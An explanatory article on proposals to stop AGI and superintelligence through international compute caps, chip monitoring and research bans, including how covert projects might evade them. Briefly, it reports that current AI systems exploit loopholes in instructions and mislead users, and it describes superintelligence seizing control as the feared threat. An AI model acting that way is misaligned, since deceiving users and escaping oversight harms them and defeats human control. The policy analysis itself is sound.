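# Global surveillance and control of AI research to prevent AGI: feasibility, evasion and the race between states

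## What it would mean to stop AGI by watching research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers think its development could end in catastrophe, and they want governments to stop anyone, anywhere, from building it. Nobody can reliably predict which new AI system will be dangerous, so their proposals focus on the large numbers of specialised computer chips a developer would need and the people who know how to improve AI methods. Governments would locate and monitor the chips, ban some kinds of research, and watch the laboratories and scientists capable of doing it. This broadly resembles nuclear arms control, but a machine learning experiment can look from outside like any other software work, while a bomb test releases radioactivity that other countries can measure.

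Most recent treaty drafts aim to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. AGI matters to the drafters mainly as the step before ASI, because an AGI that could do AI research might produce much stronger successors within months or a few years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, defines ASI as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the drafters presume that anyone who breaks the limits on training without permission is trying to build ASI, and inspectors have to establish how much computing somebody used.

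### Compute, and how to count it

A modern AI system is a neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by having computers process large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished system, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Both use compute, the processing power of chips. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to figures that Scher and colleagues cite.

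Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert stocks of them into H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in a number format common in AI work. This unit measures computing capacity, unlike FLOP, which counts the operations a job requires. At full speed, which real data centres do not sustain, one H100 would need about 128 years for a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, and a thousand would need about 47 days.

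Treaty designers start with chips because a big training run needs a lot of expensive hardware in one place, or at least under one control. It also needs good methods, and as these improve, reaching the same ability takes less compute. This algorithmic progress would slowly undo any limit on chips if researchers carried on as before. The designers therefore propose watching research too, and banning what they call restricted research, which is work that advances AI abilities or weakens the means of checking on them.

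### Why halt, and why not

The case for a halt begins with how developers make AI systems. Training produces a system's behaviour, in hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody can read well enough to say why it did something or what it would do in a new situation. Nobody can set its goals directly, either. Yet AI systems are getting better at pursuing goals through long tasks, and existing ones already exploit loopholes in their instructions and mislead their users, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would take control from people permanently. They want a worldwide pause long enough to solve that problem, which could take decades. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

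Estimates of how likely AGI is to cause a catastrophe rest on opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at everything. The other 62 per cent did not go that high. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, has put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25 per cent. These are informed guesses about something that has never happened. The MIRI group argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be intolerable, given that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. That is a fair point if the 10 per cent figure is roughly right. The group also claims that developers are not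 on track to solve the problem in time, but admits that it does not fully defend this claim.

Some computer scientists and philosophers reject the premise because they doubt that AI will ever surpass people by much, or see no reason for it to turn against them. Others accept that the stakes are high but think arms control is the wrong tool. A July 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, treats AI as a general-purpose capability, closer to an industrial base than to a class of missile. It argues that states compete over chips, factories and talent, and that counting and capping AI like a weapon is a category error. It adds that China is behind in leading models and hardware, and so gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND,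 also includes arguments that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI.

The objection about China is strongest against a pause that binds only one side. If an agreement binds both, the objection assumes that China would cheat and get away with it, which is a question about verification as much as strategy. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

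### From Vinge to the draft treaties

The argument that a ban must fail is decades older than the drafts. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030, and that events would then be beyond human control. He thought nobody could prevent this: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He expected progress to continue even if every government were in deadly fear of it. All advances in automation, he wrote, confer such a strong economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

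Vinge gave this only a few sentences, and they assume, without saying so, that the "someone else" is beyond the ban's reach. A law in one country leaves the rest of the world free to continue, but a worldwide ban with inspectors is a different case, and he did not discuss inspection there. His point about incentives has still held up well, and anyone proposing a ban has to answer it.

Seven years later Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, started from similar fears and reached the opposite conclusion. His *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", concerned genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He warned that the products of these fields might copy themselves, and that knowledge alone might then be enough for mass destruction, without any need to mine or refine uranium. He considered and dismissed defensive shields and escape into space. "The only realistic alternative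 I see is relinquishment," he wrote, meaning giving up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy saw that this meant watching people. He called for checks like those for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale", online as well as at physical sites, and expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. Scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and the courage to blow the whistle even if it harmed them personally. He also argued that verification gets harder in proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work, which is still a useful rule of thumb. By that rule, AI research would be hard to verify, because the same people use the same chips and much the same code for both kinds of work. He took hope from the American decision to abandon biological weapons, but a country can do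 that and keep its vaccine research. Joy himself noted that forbidden and legitimate work are harder to separate in the newer technologies.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil quickly replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment. Max More, a founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, also replied quickly, dismissing global relinquishment as obviously unrealistic in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*.

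An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. Some writers wanted regulation to slow its approach. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation, citing the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Carl Shulman, then at the institute that later became MIRI, examined where the nuclear comparison fails in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009).

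Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that states have more reason to agree on controlling AI than on controlling nuclear weapons, but also more to gain by cheating. States can live with one more nuclear power because of deterrence, whereas an intelligence explosion anywhere would expose every state to an accident or to domination by the winner. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the later ones coped with the delay. In an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could leave rivals many technological generations behind. Cheating would also be hard to detect because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so a treaty would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring of scientific personnel and computers" throughout the participating states. A government that cheated successfully might become strong enough to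 withstand any later sanctions.

The 2011 account is out of date in one respect. Work at the frontier of AI now takes thousands of costly, specialised chips, which gives inspectors something physical to look for. Its description of the research itself, as people trying out ideas in code, still seems about right.

The idea then reached a wider public and eventually appeared in draft treaties. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some inventions might justify surveillance of whole populations. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. MIRI's draft appeared in November 2025, one of a group of treaty proposals from 2025 and 2026. In June 2026 its lead author, Aaron Scher, published *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which lists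 28 ways governments might check compliance with a research ban.

### Seeing, complying and punishing

Arguments about such a ban tend to conflate three questions: whether anyone can detect a violation, whether researchers and states would comply, and what happens to those who do not.

Scher uses "verification" for any method that makes one party justifiably more confident that another is keeping to the rules, including some preventive measures that arms-control specialists would usually leave out. Enforcement is what governments do to prevent or punish a violation. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, it starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can extend to disrupting a project.

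A regime can detect a violation and still fail to stop it. North Korea announced its departure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments saw this happen and did not stop it. The nuclear order survived, as it survived the arsenals of India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed the treaty. The MIRI group does not think the world could survive a single comparable failure with ASI, so it calls for far more effective enforcement than the nuclear treaty has ever had.

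Compliance depends partly on the fear of getting caught and punished, but also on whether people want the rule to work. A 2026 analysis in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, warned, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." Inspections can reassure two governments that both want to stop, but they are much less useful when one would rather win. It is also a common mistake to assume that someone would run a secret laboratory just because a small one could escape detection. The people running it would risk prison and have few colleagues to talk to.

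Under most treaties, discovering a violation late is still useful because other states can punish the offender afterwards. But if Shulman and Armstrong are right about what a successful cheat would gain, discovering it after the intelligence explosion would be almost useless.

### Who might break the ban

Scher has three sorts of violator in mind, and they pose quite different problems.

Covert state projects are the hardest case. Scher imagines a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence, with very good security and perhaps hidden data centres. The main difficulty is discovering that such a project exists, since inspectors may not even suspect it. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the most likely to discover it.

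Established companies, such as Scher's examples of OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect, are highly competent at building AI, but they are generally law-abiding and known to the authorities, so inspectors would know where to find them. Under an agreement, these companies could keep running their existing models for customers, and inspectors would have to judge whether a given piece of code or experiment was prohibited. Scher favours automating these checks, with people stepping in only when something looks wrong. The companies can be safely assumed to obey the law only while their own government wants it obeyed, and a state planning to cheat would probably recruit from them.

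Rogue academics and small groups have few resources, and some may act out of ideological conviction. If they make any progress, Scher expects it to come slowly, from many contributors, or through a wholly new approach to AI. Some might publish their results, which would let inspectors find them by reading. The new approach is the worry, because a method that needed little compute would evade a system built on tracking chips, and nobody knows how likely such a method is.

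Monitoring researchers may become less effective if AI companies succeed in automating their own research, as they are trying to do. A serious project currently needs both experts and compute, and the experts are few enough to watch. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. But he expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert project could then manage with hidden chips and a copy of a capable model, and monitoring every known researcher would not reveal it.

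## Why limits on chips would not be enough

AI progress has three inputs: compute, algorithms and data. More compute lets a developer train a larger network on more material. Algorithms, meaning the network's design and training method, determine how capable the network becomes for a given amount of compute. Data is the text, images and other material the network learns from, some of which AI systems now produce. All three have grown greatly in recent years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the compute behind the largest training runs has risen about fivefold a year.

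An agreement that limited only chips would restrict computing power, but researchers could still clean data and improve algorithms with the hardware they already had.

### How fast a cap wears out

Suppose an agreement caps every training run at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, and that research continues as before, so the compute needed for any given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After about fifteen months, a run at the cap could produce a model as good as DeepSeek-R1. After four years, it could match results that once took 3⁴ = 81 times as much compute.

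Regulators could try to keep up by lowering the cap, but to cancel out a factor of 81 they would have to lower it to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Nobody could police that limit, because a single H100 at full speed could reach it in under five months.

Suppose that restrictions on research cut progress to a tenth of its former pace. Because yearly gains multiply, the slowdown divides the exponent by ten, and the total gain after four years is a factor of 3^(0.1 × 4), or about 1.6. A modest tightening of the cap would offset that gain.

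The tripling comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who looked at hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that efficiency had grown about 2.8-fold a year. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models' abilities with their training compute and release dates, has a central estimate of sixfold growth a year. Counting only the models with the best algorithms of their day raises the estimate to about ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40.

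| Yearly gain in efficiency | Factor after four years | Factor after four years at a tenth of the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 81 | 1.6 |
| 6 times | 1,296 | 2.0 |
| 9 times | 6,561 | 2.4 |

The LessWrong forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* went further. A commenter objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for poor algorithms with a great deal of compute, so later models could match them with much less. That is a good objection to using the number to measure progress at the frontier, but a treaty's designers also have to worry about catching up. Someone who wants to reproduce a dangerous ability needs only the compute it takes now, whatever the reason for the drop.

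*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), a study from the research group GovAI, reports that the estimates still differed by a factor of ten as of October 2026. The last column of the table suggests that this difference matters less than it seems, provided that restrictions on research slow progress to a tenth of its speed.

A criminal ban on frontier research might slow progress less than it reduces effort. Scher's informal guess is that a ban would cut effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. But researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, so economists usually assume that doubling the effort less than doubles the progress. By the same reasoning, cutting effort to a tenth would leave more than a tenth of the progress. If progress rises with the square root of effort, for example, about a third would remain, and the improvement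 over four years would be a factor of 4, instead of the 1.6 expected if progress fell in proportion to effort.

### Half the ideas fit on eight chips

Limits on chips might also slow research on algorithms, since researchers have to train trial networks to find out whether their ideas work. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett tried to measure how much compute this takes. He works at MIRI, and his results support the research restrictions in its draft treaty.

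He studied two leading models with published weights, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, and three earlier models that they built on. He listed 36 innovations that their developers used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. For each one, he added up the operations used for every model in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. By his count, the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at full speed could do that in half a day.

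Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under various limits. Capping total operations at the number used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would capping hardware at eight H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

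The two halves only partly overlap. Nine of the 36 innovations needed very few operations because they are faster ways to do the same calculation and can be checked without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware, and two needed the equivalent of several hundred H100s. Barnett's table lists hardware for only 23 of the innovations. Thirteen of those needed no more than eight H100s, and ten of the thirteen also took less than 10²¹ FLOP.

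Much of the work that needs a lot of hardware consists of spreading a training run across thousands of chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping ever faster chips busy takes constant effort, and that from outside this effort looks like no algorithmic progress. A small secret project could probably do without most of this work.

Eight H100s fit in one server, which would be hard for inspectors to find. Scher considers a cluster of that size larger than anything ordinary consumers own but small enough to be effectively undetectable, and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. To stop this kind of research, the parties to an agreement would have to find the people doing it or persuade them to stop.

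Barnett's figures understate the compute used, perhaps by a lot. He counted only what went into published successes, which leaves out failed experiments and the later work of checking that an idea holds up in a large model. He also could not see the methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep secret. However, the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to economise. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments, give up on weak ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small systems.

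The compute used to develop a new innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need around 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that require non-trivial training will take 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap at that level would start to hinder research itself, although it is hard to tell how much of the growth reflects need rather than bigger budgets.

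DeepSeek-V3 is the standard example of algorithms making up for scarce chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares its 2.8 million hours of chip time with the 30.8 million that Meta used, on better chips, for a similar Llama model. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been a problem for the company but the bans on advanced chips were, so the controls evidently hurt it.

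### Ideas that pay off only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), from a group at MIT, presents evidence that points the other way. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, the MIT group trained small networks, changed one component at a time, and measured how much extra compute the older version needed to reach the same result. Together, all the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Other improvements in the literature might account for another factor of ten, which leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained.

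The group's explanation is that some improvements help more in bigger training runs. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets of about 10²² FLOP, the gap grows to 352 times. The other big contribution came from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more data, which developers adopted around 2022. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and this new rule make up 88 per cent of the gains the group could account for.

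If this is right, the erosion calculation is too pessimistic, because it assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the historical rate while the cap kept compute constant. A cap would slow algorithmic progress too if much of that progress came from using more compute every year, and Gundlach and colleagues mention regulation as something that could slow it. They estimate that at very small scales, algorithms improved perhaps twentyfold in a decade, which is less than hardware did.

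The measured rate of improvement also depends heavily on the starting point. A series of ever larger transformers of a certain efficient type improves by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but has a fixed twofold advantage over ordinary transformers. A treaty would start from today's methods, so a rate based on the methods of 2012 may be a poor guide to future progress.

These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, against hundreds of billions in a modern system, and the totals are sensitive to how well LSTMs would have done at sizes nobody has tried. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An estimate cited in the study suggests that this shift improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training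 compute, but the models need more compute each time someone uses them. A cap on training alone would not cover that extra compute.

The transformer shows how both studies can be right. By the MIT group's estimate, it accounts for most of the progress of the past decade, and its full value appears only in large training runs. Yet its inventors needed less computing power than one modern chip provides. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the rule for balancing network size and data took about 10²³ FLOP, more than two thousand times as much as the transformer needed. Inspectors watching chips could therefore probably have caught the work on the balancing rule, but they would have missed the transformer.

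Chip monitoring might still catch a group trying to use a new idea, even if it cannot stop small experiments. Engineers in the industry report that many ideas that do well in small tests fail in larger ones, so a group has to try a promising idea at scale before trusting it. Gundlach and colleagues add that some valuable ideas may look useless in small tests, and researchers without big clusters would discard them. Scher concludes that anyone seriously pushing the frontier would need more chips and so be easier to detect. Monitoring helps less against a project that builds on published methods, because others have already tested them.

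### When programs do the research

Both studies deal with human researchers, but the leading companies are quickly handing parts of the work to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) tracks how often the company's agents finish the research jobs that staff give them. Between March and October, estimated success rose from 23 to 46 per cent for jobs that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for jobs of four to eight hours. Agents did much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the software that serves models to users.

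Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. People also still come up with most of the ideas. The pre-training researchers credited every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to a human. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited it with key insights.

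METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a larger effect at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, but the conclusions are public, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI caused about 80 per cent of it. Most of this contribution came from AI helping people, and AI had so far done little work fully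 independently.

There is good reason to doubt that full automation is close. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's capability update that month, included some tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's own figures fall well short of what benchmark trends predict for real work, and that the gap is widening. Even so, success on multi-hour research tasks at least doubled in seven months.

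In Tadepalli's model of AI research, the number of automated researchers equals the number of chips multiplied by the research each chip can do. Better algorithms let each chip do more research, so a covert project's automated workforce would grow even if it added no chips.

Tadepalli then asks when automated research could keep accelerating with the chips and the human staff both fixed. Each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both the automated workforce and the limit that tasks still needing people place on total output. His central estimates are 1.07 doublings for the workforce and 3.45 for the limit, so both conditions are met, the first only barely. With the uncertainty included, progress keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of his simulations.

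A hidden data centre is close to the case he describes, because its operators could not easily buy more chips or hire more people. But the comparison overstates what they could do, because his model covers only the chips that run automated researchers and leaves out the compute those researchers would need for experiments and for training new models. A secret project would have to divide a small stock of chips among all three uses. He also assumes that many weak researchers cannot replace a strong one, so thousands of copies of a mediocre AI system might make no progress.

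Tom Davidson, who studies such feedback loops, notes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that if much algorithmic progress depends on scale, automated research might go much more slowly once training compute could no longer grow. But he thinks Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments will hold everything back. METR also identified no clear bottleneck for the next twelve months, which he counts as evidence against a slowdown.

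The main consequence for monitoring is that chips come to matter more than people. A secret laboratory with a thousand scientists has a thousand possible informants, and other researchers will notice who has stopped publishing. A laboratory with twenty scientists and many AI agents has far fewer possible informants and fewer absences to notice. Scher points out that AI systems are trivially easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially smaller models that run on consumer hardware. His list of measures therefore includes preventing the development and spread of AI systems able to do AI research. Once a copy of such a system is in the wrong hands, the remaining defence is to find the chips it runs on. The number of chips a state could hide has to be estimated separately.

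On declared chips, automating research could help inspectors, because an AI agent's instructions and output pass through a computer they can monitor, unlike a scientist's thoughts. Constantly monitoring software also raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring people.

### Could AGI run on modest hardware?

A minority view holds that focusing on large data centres may be a mistake, because a different approach to AI could need very little compute. Its proponents usually cite the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, while one H100 chip can draw 700. A child also learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model. The brain learns far more efficiently than current AI, and no law of physics prevents machines from doing the same.

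There are two ways to get there, and one is the gradual erosion already described. If efficiency tripled every year, even for work on a single chip, after about four and a half years of progress one H100 could produce a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 in one year instead of 128. At a tenth of the pace, that progress would take 44 years. However, DeepSeek-R1 is far short of AGI, and the finding that algorithms have improved much more slowly at small scales counts against this route.

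The other way chip limits could fail is through a sudden discovery. Gundlach and colleagues' history gives this some support, since most of the gains came from one change of design rather than steady improvements. But it gives no example of a design that made large systems unnecessary, and the transformer increased the advantage of having the most chips. Still, researchers have had little reason to look for methods that work best on small machines while large ones were available. A ban on large training runs would give them a reason, as Barnett's remarks about scarcity imply.

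## What the draft agreements would forbid

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would require governments to cap training runs, move most AI chips into monitored buildings and outlaw research that could make the cap useless. Its numbers are the drafters' best guesses, which they expect negotiators to revise.

### Training runs and chip clusters

The rules for a new training run depend on how much compute it takes.

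| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Developers need no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, use only approved methods and accept monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may train |

The ban would cover training runs much smaller than some that companies have already completed. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit, starting with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to leave a margin for better algorithms.

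People could keep using older models, many of which anyone can already download, but developers could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. This limit is meant to prevent large improvements.

For a training run between the two main limits, a developer would submit the training code, give officials supervised access to the data and wait for written approval from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese, either of whom could refuse. The inspectors would compare the code with the AI Technique Whitelist, a list of approved training methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research, so the list would also help to enforce the research ban. Officials could make exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

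Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. Governments would therefore have 120 days to move every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. At a realistic but optimistic speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The drafters accept that someone with undeclared chips could pass the 10²² limit, and rely on small clusters being too slow to pass the 10²⁴ limit.

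That protection would weaken as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled every year, as the drafters assume, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years.

### The research ban and who would run it

The draft would restrict research on training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the compute needed to train it. It would also restrict research on methods for training outside monitored facilities, on advances in AI chip manufacturing, and on faster or more efficient chip designs. Scientists could still work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, as long as the work did not advance AI's general abilities.

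An international office, the Research Controls division, would class each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and let the office review it. Nobody could carry out banned research, or help others do so by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it.

American law has a precedent for restricting knowledge in this way. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out independently. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI methods would probably raise the same question.

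The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other states might later join. The council could act only by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, under the council, would maintain the thresholds, definitions and whitelist, and either government could veto its decisions. In an emergency, its director-general could immediately change a threshold or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

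A closely related treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. The draft has the same limits on training and chips but shares power more widely. An International Superintelligence Agency would answer to a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and most decisions would need only a majority. If the agency neither answered a developer's report within 30 days nor asked for more time, the training run could go ahead.

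Its research ban is broader than the one in the November draft. It covers improvements of any size in ability or efficiency, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November draft restricts work on those other kinds only if it would materially advance progress towards ASI or undermine verification.

### Plan A: more chips and public research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends a very different approach in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies keep training more capable models with more and more chips, while governments slow the search for better algorithms and make companies publish their research. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at AI that outperforms top human experts, and the pause can last until the safety problems are solved.

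Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, explained its principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments would buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion. Companies would disclose how they train models and what they do in their research clusters, though customers would keep some privacy. Access to AI would spread widely, so that no company or government had an enormous lead.

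Kokotajlo also wants the growth in computing to be reversible. If the deal collapsed after several years of building, the two countries would destroy the data centres built since it began. Otherwise they could race with ten or even a hundred times as many chips as before. Even with these measures, he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent.

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and let other countries verify what those companies were doing, with no single world regulator. Governments would bargain over any disagreements. In the scenario's example from 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model pick up new abilities after release. American regulators want to ban it because they rely on testing models before release, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The two presidents bargain and threaten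 each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the LessWrong forum, argues that international agreements are supposed to replace this sort of contest with a procedure, and that governments would hesitate to sign one that left every important dispute to threats. A co-author of the plan replied that bargaining with full information would still be better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose a better structure. This reply is a reasonable defence of the plan as an improvement, but it does not address the worry that governments would refuse to sign.

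The MIRI draft would handle the same dispute more predictably. Developers could not use continual learning in any run above 10²² FLOP until the technical body put it on the whitelist, and the United States could veto its addition. The method would stay forbidden while the two governments disagreed. But the vetoes could also weaken the agreement, because if a new kind of AI fell outside the existing definition of restricted research, either government could block a permanent extension of the ban to cover it.

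### What each plan gives a cheat

The two groups treat knowledge differently because they have different plans for the time they hope to gain. MIRI wants no new frontier models, possibly for decades. Outsiders would then have little need to examine new training methods, and each published improvement would permanently weaken the cap. Under Plan A, companies would keep building more capable systems, and outside scientists would need to know how those systems work to judge whether they are safe. Publication would also make it harder for a company or government to give its AI hidden loyalties, and would remove much of the reason to race for better algorithms, since competitors would learn of any discovery immediately.

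Plan A's rough guess is that 67 per cent of new algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under its scheme, compared with 14 per cent if researchers worked in sealed sites that they could not leave. It accepts these leaks because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects, and because it expects that a project with smuggled chips could not keep up with the public ones.

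How much a cheat would gain from the published ideas depends on whether they work without a large cluster. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement defended the plan by saying that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which is close to what Gundlach and colleagues found for the years up to 2023. But a single published method that worked well on a few chips could defeat the plan, and no government could erase knowledge of it.

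Under MIRI's rules, a covert project would start with everything published before the ban, but its researchers would then have to make their own discoveries with few colleagues and no new papers, which would slow them down. However, a modest advance could put the project ahead of the rest of the world because everyone else would have stopped, whereas under Plan A it would have to overtake public projects that were still improving.

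In the same discussion, a critic of Plan A suggested a compromise in which only researchers with security clearances would learn advanced methods, and Chinese and American officials would work in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that if those laboratories discovered a very efficient route to ASI, both governments would know it and each could secretly use it. The critic agreed that this would still be very bad, and defended the restrictions mainly as a way to delay the discovery. One of Plan A's authors was open to tighter restrictions if there were political will for them, but worried that they would damage public debate about the risks. The authors also called a complete shutdown a serious proposal that might even be better than their own plan.

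### A ban in one country

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress in September 2026 to ban superintelligence nationally. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of the bill, proposes making the ban permanent and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements.

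The bill's sponsors define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Despite the bill's name, the first part of that definition describes AGI. The definition also covers any system that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. A legal model might therefore become illegal without being changed, because someone had found a better way to upgrade it.

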